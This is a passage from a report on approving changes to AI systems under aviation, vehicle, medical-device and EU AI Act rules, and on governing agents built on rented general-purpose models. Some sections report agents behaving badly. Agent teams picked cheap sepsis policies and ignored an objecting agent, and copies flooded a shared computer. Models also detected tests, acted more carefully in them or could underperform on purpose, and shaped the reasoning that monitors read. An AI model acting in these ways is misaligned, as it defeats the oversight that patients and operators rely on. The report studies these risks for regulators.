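3. Decide which evidence to keep, which to repeat and what new evidence they need.
4. Run the tests, including a few on parts that should be unaffected, in case they missed a connection.
5. Decide whether an authority or assessor has to approve the change.

The third step might produce this list:

| Claim | What to do | Reason |
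|---|---|---|
| The brakes stop the shuttle within 12 m | Keep the evidence | The brakes do not use images |
| The planner learns of a person at least 20 m ahead | Check again | At 10 m/s, the shuttle travels 0.4 m further before the image arrives |
| The detector misses at most 1 person in 500 | Repeat the tests | The images differ from those in the old test |
| Nobody can tamper with the images | Do new tests | The new camera has a wireless connection |

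Retraining a model is harder to analyse than replacing a part. A programmer who edits the code for the shuttle's doors can show that the brake code is unchanged, but retraining can change the whole network, so any earlier test result may no longer hold.

The total number of errors can also be misleading. Suppose the old detector missed 20 of the 10,000 people in a test, and the retrained one misses 15. If the old version found 10 of those 15, and most of the 10 use wheelchairs, the detector has improved on average but become more dangerous for wheelchair users. Developers therefore need to compare the two versions person by person.

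### Four ways to approve a change

| Mechanism | What an outsider examines | When |
|---|---|---|
| Supplemental type certificate (aircraft) | The change and everything it affects | Before anyone flies with it |
| Update management system (road vehicles) | The maker's procedures, and updates that affect the approval | At least every three years, and before such an update |
| Predetermined change control plan (US medical devices) | A plan for future changes | Usually together with the device |
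| Substantial modification (EU AI Act) | The modified system, if it needs a notified body | Before release, unless the change was planned |

#### Supplemental type certificates

Suppose a company wants to fit a satellite antenna to the roof of an airliner that another company designed. It first classifies the change. A minor change has no appreciable effect on things like weight, strength or reliability, but the antenna needs a hole in the fuselage, so this change is major.

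The company and the authority then settle which rules apply. They start from the rules in force on the date of the new application, but the company may use older ones for areas the change does not affect, or if the change is not "significant". A change is significant if, for example, the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

Next, the company shows that the antenna and everything it affects comply with the requirements, including the strength of the fuselage around the hole and the load on the electrical system. The authority then issues a supplemental type certificate, which covers the modification and its effect on the original design. Before fitting the antenna to an aircraft, the installer must check that it is compatible with any earlier modifications to that aircraft.

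Requiring approval for each major change gives it close scrutiny, but the process is slow. If approval took eight months, it could not keep up with a network that developers retrained every three months.

#### UN Regulation No. 156

Car makers send out software updates too often for an authority to examine each one. UN Regulation No. 156, which governments adopted in 2020, therefore requires the manufacturer to have a software-update management system. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024. An authority or its technical service audits the manufacturer's procedures, and the resulting certificate lasts up to three years.

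For each update, the manufacturer must record which software versions it changes and determine whether it affects any system that has type approval. If the update only adds a radio station, the manufacturer records its reasoning and releases it. If the update changes how the car brakes, the manufacturer must first ask the authority whether the approval needs extending. The car must reject software that does not come from the manufacturer. If an installation fails, the car must restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

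The manufacturer first judges whether an update matters, so a mistake at that point can keep the authority from ever looking at it. The regulation covers how updates are managed and installed but has no measure of how well a retrained model drives, so a worse model could be installed through a fully compliant procedure. Evidence of how well the model drives has to come from other rules, such as those on automated driving.

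#### Predetermined change control plans

With a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer asks the FDA to approve future changes in advance. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often they will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every device will receive the same version.
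- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The current version of the guidance is the one the FDA reissued in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but if a manufacturer departs from its authorised plan, the device generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized.

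The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device application. If it finds problems that the manufacturer cannot resolve, it may authorise the device without the plan. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. The changes have to stay within the device's intended use, so software that detects strokes could not become software that detects tumours. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for a model to keep learning by itself or for the manufacturer to replace it.

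Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. They call this a possible "missed opportunity" and could not identify what holds manufacturers back. Outsiders cannot always see what the FDA agreed to. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the public documents mentioned a protocol for 83% of the plans and an impact assessment for 72%.

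#### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The European Commission's online text of *Recital 128* gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. According to the Commission's text of *Article 43*, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using it.

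When a modified product needs a new assessment, the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the modification doesn't affect, according to the European Commission's general guide to product rules. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points to this guidance, which in effect describes a change impact analysis.

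Article 43 makes an exception for systems that keep learning after sale, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. A model that the provider retrains in-house should qualify too, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A provider might set pass marks for every group of patients, or write only that it will retrain the model each year on similar data.

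The difference matters most where no notified body is involved. The provider of the CV-screening tool assesses its own product, so it would approve its own plan and later decide whether its updates followed that plan. With an FDA plan, someone outside the company has at least read the pass marks. CERRE suggests that the Commission publish criteria and lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial. Such lists could settle CERRE's borderline cases, such as retraining a recruitment tool on the latest year's applications or lowering its cut-off score for the shortlist.

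The grace period exempts designs already on sale when the high-risk rules start, but any significant change to the design ends it, which gives providers a reason not to fix old systems. Suppose a provider discovers in 2029 that its old recruitment tool rejects too many women. It may have to comply with the whole Act if it retrains the tool to fix the problem, but not if it leaves the tool alone. The exception for planned changes is unlikely to help, because a tool that never had a conformity assessment under the Act has no approved plan. Laws against discrimination still apply, but someone has to notice the bias and complain.

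### A stroke model and a new scanner

Suppose the company that makes the stroke software trained it on brain scans from two brands of scanner, A and B. It finds 92% of strokes on those scans. Hospitals now want to use it with brand C, whose images are grainier, so the company adds scans from C and retrains the model.

#### In the United States

The company first checks whether its authorised plan covers the change. The FDA lists new makes and models of scanner among the changes that may be suitable for a plan. Suppose the plan includes brand C and sets two conditions, both of which have to allow for statistical uncertainty:

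- On scans from C, the new version must find at least 88% of strokes.
- On scans from A and B, it must not find more than 2 percentage points fewer strokes than the old version.

The company tests the new version on brand C scans from 500 stroke patients. The version finds 460 of the strokes, or 92%, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at about 89.6%, so it meets the first condition. With only 100 patients and the same 92%, the interval would have started at about 86.7%, and the version would have failed.

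On 1,000 stroke scans from A and B, however, the old version finds 920 strokes and the new one only 890. The new version is worse for the hospitals that already use the system, so the company can't release it under the plan. The company retrains the model with a better balance of scans and tests it on fresh ones. This time the new version finds 20 strokes that the old one missed and misses 26 that the old one found. The net loss is 0.6 percentage points, or 1.9 at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, which is just inside the limit.

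If the retrained version also passes on fresh scans from C and does not raise too many false alarms, the company records the results, updates the instructions and releases it without the FDA examining this version first. If the plan had not mentioned new scanners, the company would probably have needed a new application.

At least one company has done something similar. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. Under its plan, the retrained version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original device. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the developers had to check that the new version was no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

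#### In the European Union

In the EU, the company must comply with two laws. Under medical device law, its notified body must approve a change that could affect the device's safety or performance, and adding a new brand of scanner probably could. The company sends the notified body the same test results and waits for a decision.

From August 2028 the AI Act's rules will apply as well. If the company planned for new scanners in its first assessment under the Act, the retraining is not a substantial modification. Otherwise, the notified body has to reassess the software, although it could keep the evidence on matters like record-keeping and concentrate on the data and accuracy. A plan under the AI Act does not remove the need for approval under device law. According to *Governing medical AI*, device law has no direct equivalent of a substantial modification, so the company has to ask two different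 questions about the same change.

A proposed reform of EU medical device law would introduce change control plans there too. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* warns that these plans would help only with changes the manufacturer can predict when applying, and that manufacturers often cannot predict changes to new kinds of AI.

#### When the update reaches other systems

An update to one AI system can pass every test and still cause problems in another. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before an operation, and another uses the estimate to set the sensitivity of the patient's alarm on the ward. Suppose the first system used to rate 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk, and an update reduces this to 150. Fifty patients now get a less sensitive alarm, although nobody has changed the alarm system. The update followed an approved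 plan, so neither system has been substantially modified. The hospital is best placed to notice the problem, but only if the supplier of the first system tells it about the update.

### Monitoring as part of the approval

Tests before release can't show how a system will perform years later, so many approvals depend on monitoring. For example, Tesla sends the RDW monthly reports, and US federal computer systems are monitored continuously. The company that makes the stroke software could collect complaints and reports of harm, and track how often doctors overrule the results and whether the scans change in ways such as brightness or the patients' ages.

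The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan. In the July 2026 amendments, the European Union dropped a planned compulsory template for this plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

A gradual decline is easy to miss. *AEGIS* points out that it does not count as a reportable event, so the FDA's incident database can't capture it. Suppose the stroke software falls from finding 92% of strokes to 86%. At a hospital with 200 stroke patients a year, it would miss 28 strokes instead of 16, or one extra a month. That is too few for any one doctor to notice, but if ten such hospitals pooled their results, the change would stand out after about a month. Somebody also has to find out which patients had a stroke, since the software's output does not show its mistakes.

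A company is more likely to act on its monitoring if it decides in advance what result will make it stop. It might agree to warn hospitals if the share falls below 90% and to withdraw the software below 85%. If the company does not act, authorities can usually suspend the approval or order a recall.

In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 of its driverless taxis after 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. It had finished installing the corrected software in December 2024, so the recall mainly put the defect and the fix on the public record.

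The second recall, in December 2025, covered 3,067 cars that could drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such incidents since the start of the school year, and said five of them happened after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. The district's count gave the regulator evidence from outside the company that the first fix had not worked.

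### Do plans agreed in advance weaken scrutiny?

The main objection to change control plans is that the regulator approves a version that does not exist yet. The manufacturer later chooses the data, runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed. Small losses can also add up. If each update may be 2 percentage points worse than the last, software that starts at 92% could fall to 82% after five updates.

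Supporters reply that the regulator sets the pass marks before anyone knows the results, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to pick a flattering test. The losses cannot add up if each version must also meet the original targets, as Fibresolve's did. The alternative may be no update at all. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper by a surgeons' society, argues that without well-designed plans, useful improvements would reach patients late. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers in Europe to leave their models unchanged.

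The reply is convincing only if the tests are good, and the evidence for many medical AI devices is limited. IntuitionLabs, a software company, summarises a review of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared. Manufacturers cited data from a randomised trial for only 1.6% of them and reported patients' health outcomes for fewer than 1%. They recalled 5.8% of the devices, mostly because of software defects. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* adds that manufacturers evaluate many AI devices mainly on old data or fixed test sets, which the FDA says are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a working hospital. A plan that reruns such a test after each update will have the same weaknesses.

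In 2025, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues studied recalls among 950 AI devices. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices without clinical validation. This suggests that better testing before release would have caught some of the defects, but the study could not prove it, because devices with and without validation may differ in other ways. A low recall rate is not clear evidence of safety, because a manufacturer that does not check for a decline in performance may not discover that a device needs recalling.

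None of these studies compared devices with and without a change control plan, and there are still too few plans for a reliable comparison. The small number also makes closer checking practical. The FDA could keep a set of scans that manufacturers never see and test a sample of the updated versions on them, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated 20% of the auditors' readings. The FDA would then know, before the plans become common, how far it can trust manufacturers' own tests.

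## Systems built on general-purpose models and agents

The company that makes the stroke software owns its model and decides when to retrain it. Many other companies rent a general-purpose model, which can do a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chat assistants. They access it over the internet and cannot examine its weights or stop the developer from replacing it. They often use it as an agent, meaning it plans its own steps and operates other software to carry them out. No authority has approved the model for the job they give it.

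### An agent in a rail depot

Suppose a railway operator uses such a system to decide when its trains come in for maintenance. The system reads fault reports, reserves places in the workshop, orders parts and takes trains out of the timetable. It never touches a train, but if it postpones a brake inspection for too long, passengers will travel on a train with worn brakes. An assessor could ask three questions about each part:

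| Part | Does it have a specification? | Has anyone approved it? | Is the version fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Only the developer's general description of how it should behave | Not for this task | Until the developer retires it |
| Instructions to the model | They are the specification | Perhaps the depot manager | Until somebody edits them |
| Retrieval, which finds passages in manuals and fault reports | For the manuals, but not for choosing the right passage | The train maker approved the manuals | No, because new reports arrive daily |
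| Tools, such as the booking program | Yes | The operator tested them with human users | Until a supplier updates them |
| Memory, the agent's notes on earlier jobs | No | No | No, it changes with every job |
| Other agents, for spare parts and staff rosters | A short description of each role | No | Only as long as the model behind them |
| Monitor, which blocks dangerous plans | Yes, if it is a conventional program | Possibly | Yes, if the operator controls it |

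An agent's instructions come closest to a specification for the whole system. In aviation software, every requirement must have a test, and the evidence must pass review by someone who did not produce it. Zietsman points out that no regulator applies such a rule to an agent's instructions, and cites a finding that 37% of documents governing AI systems fall below a minimum quality standard. That standard comes from Zietsman's own research programme, so the figure is only a rough guide.

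"Check the plan before accepting it" is a typical weak instruction because it leaves open what to check and what to do if the plan is wrong. Zietsman also wants each document to state when it stops being valid. For example, the depot's instructions might expire whenever the operator buys a new type of train, and stay invalid until someone shows that they still work.

### Why the usual schemes fit badly

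Conformity assessment starts from an intended purpose. The designers of the airport sign reader could list the light, visibility and distances it had to handle. The developer of a general-purpose model can't make such a list, because customers use the model for tasks as different as writing legal letters, planning school lessons and reviewing train brake faults. The developer can measure general abilities, but a high score in a physics exam is weak evidence that the model will notice when two fault reports describe the same brake. A company that puts the model to a high-risk use may become the provider under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, and would then have a provider's duties but little of the evidence needed to meet them.

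The model's behaviour also depends on the rest of the system. In a simulated clinic described below, a team of agents handled 71% of urgent patients correctly, and 95% after researchers gave every agent three extra instructions. The model was the same, so an approval of the model would have covered both versions of the team.

Finally, the developer can change or retire a hosted model. Suppose the depot's system has produced 3,000 plans without a dangerous error. By the 3/n rule, its error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Then the developer withdraws that version. The operator can run old cases through the new one, but the 3,000 good plans came from a different model. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, notes that such statistical guarantees hold only for the tested configuration. Read strictly, that would rule out a guarantee for any system whose memory changes every day.

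Tan suggests deciding separately for each unit of work whether AI should take part and how someone will check the result. In a trial, Tan divided the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing into 17 units. An AI wrote the program that defined the part's shape, which was used in the analysis only after passing 23 fixed checks. Established software did the calculations. Some calculated stresses looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that they were precise enough, so those results went to an engineer for a decision.

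In the depot, a short conventional program could reject any plan that lets a train pass its inspection limit. The check works whichever model wrote the plan, so it still works after the model is updated. But Tan warns that a checker can apply its rule perfectly while the rule leaves out part of what people need. If an agent wrongly records an inspection as done, the program will accept the plan.

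### Failures between agents

The depot uses several agents, and testing each one alone may miss problems that arise between them. In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues examined seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that they identified 14 kinds of failure. About 42% of failures came from poor specification or design, such as unclear roles, and about 37% from breakdowns between agents, such as conflicting assumptions. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the researchers' view that better models alone would not be enough to prevent these failures.

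#### One agent for each person

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent serving everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. They built 77 scenarios in which people's requests competed for a limited resource, and usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

One setting was a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move a routine appointment, then rebook and notify the patient it had displaced. The table gives the share of urgent cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. In these scenarios, the facts that showed a case was urgent arrived over several phone calls:

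| Model | One agent for all patients | One agent per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% |

When a single call contained all the facts, GPT-5.6-sol's team nearly matched the single agent, scoring 92.8% against 96.8%. In 80% of the cases the Opus 5 team missed, some agent had every relevant fact by the end, but nobody booked the patient in time. Often the agent had offered a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. When agents received three extra instructions, to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from any caller, and to book before ending the call, the Opus 5 team did better than the single agent, which had scored 84% across all the clinic scenarios.

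In another setting, people's assistants put together a shared order or booking, and one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medicine. The request was on its way to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases, but the agent saw it before ordering in only 47 to 67%. Agents that each pass a test of reading and following requests could therefore still get the order wrong as a group.

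The researchers applied a conventional fix, blocking the order until the agent had read its messages. With the block in place, 73% of Opus 5's failed cases succeeded, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without it.

These were simulations in which the researchers deliberately made the requests conflict. A single coordinator is also not always possible. The depot's parts supplier, for example, may insist on its own agent.

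#### Teams with a common goal

Agents that share a goal can cause problems too. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model working alone with a team of agents built on the same model across 12 business tasks. In one task, the AI had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The teams found the cheapest policies, which also missed the most cases of sepsis.

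Ten other tasks came from real cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies, for example over discriminatory lending. Human raters scored the proposals for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, without knowing which came from teams. Teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and single agents' proposals 0.72. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap in the automatic scores.

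The transcripts suggest two causes. First, a manager agent divided the work into narrow jobs, and the agents doing them tended not to consider the ethics of the whole task. Second, when an agent did object, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. In the depot, an agent that only had to reduce workshop costs might never consider the brakes.

These results come from Claude Opus 4.1, and Shen and colleagues found similarly large gaps with Claude Sonnet 4. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores almost disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same in a news recommendation task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that the safety of such systems is determined by the pattern of interaction, not by alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend).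 The improvement with Opus 4.5 counts against the strongest version of that view.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that studies of this kind do not establish that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand, so some of the problems may have come from the agents themselves. This makes little practical difference to an assessor, because tests of the single agent did not predict the team's behaviour.

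#### Copies that make the same mistake

Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice at the same time. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents shared a computer that could handle only a limited number of jobs. Each tried to get ahead by submitting requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the computer accepted 117 jobs. A single agent behaving this way might have caused little trouble.

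Copies are also poor at checking one another. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study in which three agents sorting cases by urgency made joint errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

Anthropic also tested groups of four agents that had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together pointed to the right one. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. So if only one of the depot's agents has read the report about brake wear, the others may outvote it.

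#### Testing the whole group

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), recommends assembling all the agents as the operator will use them and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. This takes a long time. Paliskara and colleagues needed about 370 hours to run 74 scenarios once each in every arrangement, one after another. An operator would have to repeat at least some of the testing whenever the developer replaced the model.

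### What stands in for certification of the model

If an operator can't fully test what it rents, it would help to have an approval of the model itself. None exists, but four arrangements partly fill the gap:

| Arrangement | Who judges | Against what | Who can refuse release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer first, then the Commission | The code and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | The developer, though the Commission can order a model off the market later |
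| Safety framework or safety case | The developer | Its own limits on risk | The developer |
| White House accord | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company's own controls | The company |
| Embedded assessors | Outside experts working in the company | A scope agreed with the company | The company |

#### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess those models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and report to the Commission's AI Office. With some exceptions, they must also bring in independent evaluators.

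Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it apply whether or not a developer signs. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, an overview of the law's timetable, the Commission presents the code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models, so a developer that follows the code carefully may still have to show that it complies with the law.

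#### Safety frameworks and safety cases

The largest developers have written safety frameworks that specify which model capabilities trigger stricter precautions. For example, a framework might require stronger security once a model can give real help to someone trying to attack a power grid. Frameworks can also stop a release. Reuters reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. But OpenAI wrote those standards, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and it could have chosen to release the model.

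A safety case applies the same thinking to one model. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that a developer could make:

- The model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- It is capable, but the controls around it would stop it.
- It is capable and the controls might fail, but it can be trusted not to try.
- AI advisers that have themselves proved trustworthy judge it to be safe.

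The first argument is the easiest to test, but as models improve, developers can no longer use it and have to rely on the others, for which the evidence is weaker. An offshore operator has to convince a regulator with its safety case before production starts, but an AI developer can release a model without any authority accepting its safety case.

#### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor also assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

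*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, under the accord, the companies must hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Auditors may therefore start work before there is a standard to audit against. The accord sets no deadline for them to finish. It also lets each company choose its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did when their auditors hid a lot of pollution.

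The accord is at least public. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the government had not released the text of another voluntary framework between it and the leading developers. Without the text, outsiders can't judge whether a company has kept to the framework.

#### Embedded assessors

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had been given access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

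OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

This reverses the arrangement at Boeing, where company employees make findings on behalf of the FAA. METR's staff work for neither the company they examine nor a regulator. A bank examiner's agency can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Publication may still strongly motivate a company that cares about its reputation. Someone with daily access can also ask awkward questions before decisions are made, unlike an auditor who arrives afterwards.

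### When a model recognises a test

All these arrangements rely heavily on tests, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the official emissions test. A language model can do something similar without being programmed to, because it was trained on a great deal of text about AI testing and may detect that a scenario looks artificial.

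OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's testing, describes more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). Testers have often looked for such signs in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this method is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

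Suppose the depot's supplier runs 3,000 simulated plans and finds no dangerous error. That would normally put the error rate below 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognises 90% of the simulations and is more careful in them, only the other 300 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a simulation. The upper bound on the error rate for that behaviour rises to 1 in 100, and the supplier doesn't know which 300 runs to use.

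A test can still be useful when the model recognises it as a test. A pilot knows when a check is taking place in a simulator, but the check still shows whether the pilot can land with one engine. Recognition affects tests of what a model chooses to do more than tests of what it can do, unless the model deliberately does badly on the latter. The argument that a model can be trusted depends on tests of what it chooses to do.

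Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real work. They can also suppress the internal signals by which a model represents a situation as a test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. A simpler method for the depot is a few months of shadow operations, like those EASA has proposed for aircraft. The model would receive real fault reports, although it may still detect that nobody acts on its plans.

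### Proposals for stronger control

#### Licensing models

One proposal would require developers to get a government's permission to train or release their most powerful models. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

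The case for approving the model itself is that some of its dangers are present wherever it is used. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a hospital or depot that uses it cannot remove that danger by writing better instructions. Only a few companies train such models, so an authority would have a manageable number of decisions to make.

Critics reply that approving the model would cover too little, because many failures depend on how customers use it. Supporters can accept this and still want someone to check for the few dangers that come from the model itself. A harder objection to answer is that nobody has agreed how safe a model must be or how to measure its safety, so an approval could look more reliable than the evidence behind it, as the approval of the Boeing 787's batteries did.

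David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that established companies will shape rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Exempting developers below a certain threshold would partly address this, but the largest companies know most about where that threshold should be.

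#### Authorising each deployment

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes approving each use of a model. An assessor would look at the model together with its data, the actions it can take, the people who supervise it, the means of shutting it down and the intended use. The resulting AI Deployment Authorisation Score consists of five marks from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability. Each country would set thresholds for each field, such as health care.

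Every mark has to reach its threshold, so an excellent result in one area can't make up for a poor one in another. Where safety is at stake, the bottom of each mark's uncertainty range must also reach the threshold. If every threshold were 80 and the depot's system scored 84 for control, with a range from 78 to 90, it would fail even if it scored 95 for everything else. An approved system receives a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date, and the authority can suspend or revoke the certificate after an incident.

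This suits the depot much better than a licence for the model, because it covers the instructions, tools and people. Saparning argues that there is not yet a formal mechanism for deciding whether a particular AI system may operate in a particular place. US federal agencies already make a similar decision when they authorise a computer system, although they mainly consider security.

The scoring is the weakest part. Saparning defines the mark for risk by the probability and severity of harm, so the rule works only if a high mark means low risk. There is also no agreed way to give a system 84 out of 100 for alignment. Saparning would protect the evidence with cryptographic fingerprints, which can show whether anybody has altered a test report but not whether the test was bad.

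The number of deployments is another problem. If 10,000 organisations each used five agents, assessors would face 50,000 applications, and replacing a popular model could reopen thousands of them. Authorities could limit the requirement to dangerous uses and let applicants share evidence about common parts, as US agencies do with cloud services. However, an error in the shared evidence would then affect everyone who relied on it.

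#### Courts and liability

A third group of proposals lets developers release models without permission and gives courts a role instead. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that the draft would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

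Supporters of court control can argue that an official who could block products without a judge might do so for political ends. But the draft would make the government prove the danger, although the developer has most of the evidence. After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain instead made offshore operators show that their platforms were safe. Waiting until a danger is imminent may also leave too little time for a hearing.

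Requiring developers to disclose more would help courts as well as the public. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would build a federal framework on state laws such as California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The blueprint would also strengthen CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

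A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new product liability directive that counts software, including AI, as a product. Under the directive, an injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, but does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

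The incentive weakens when the harm could exceed what the company owns. If a model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing €50 billion of damage, and its developer is worth €1 billion, the expected damage is €500 million a year, but the developer can expect to pay only €10 million. It therefore has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer with more money at stake would want to inspect the company before covering it. But insurers would need to estimate how likely such a loss is, with little past experience to go on.

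With smaller accidents, the difficulty is establishing who was at fault. If the depot's system postpones an inspection and a train's brakes fail, the operator may blame the software firm, and the software firm may blame the model's developer. To decide between them, a court would need to know which version of the model was running, what its instructions were and what was in its memory that day. The operator can supply this information only if someone decided beforehand to keep it.
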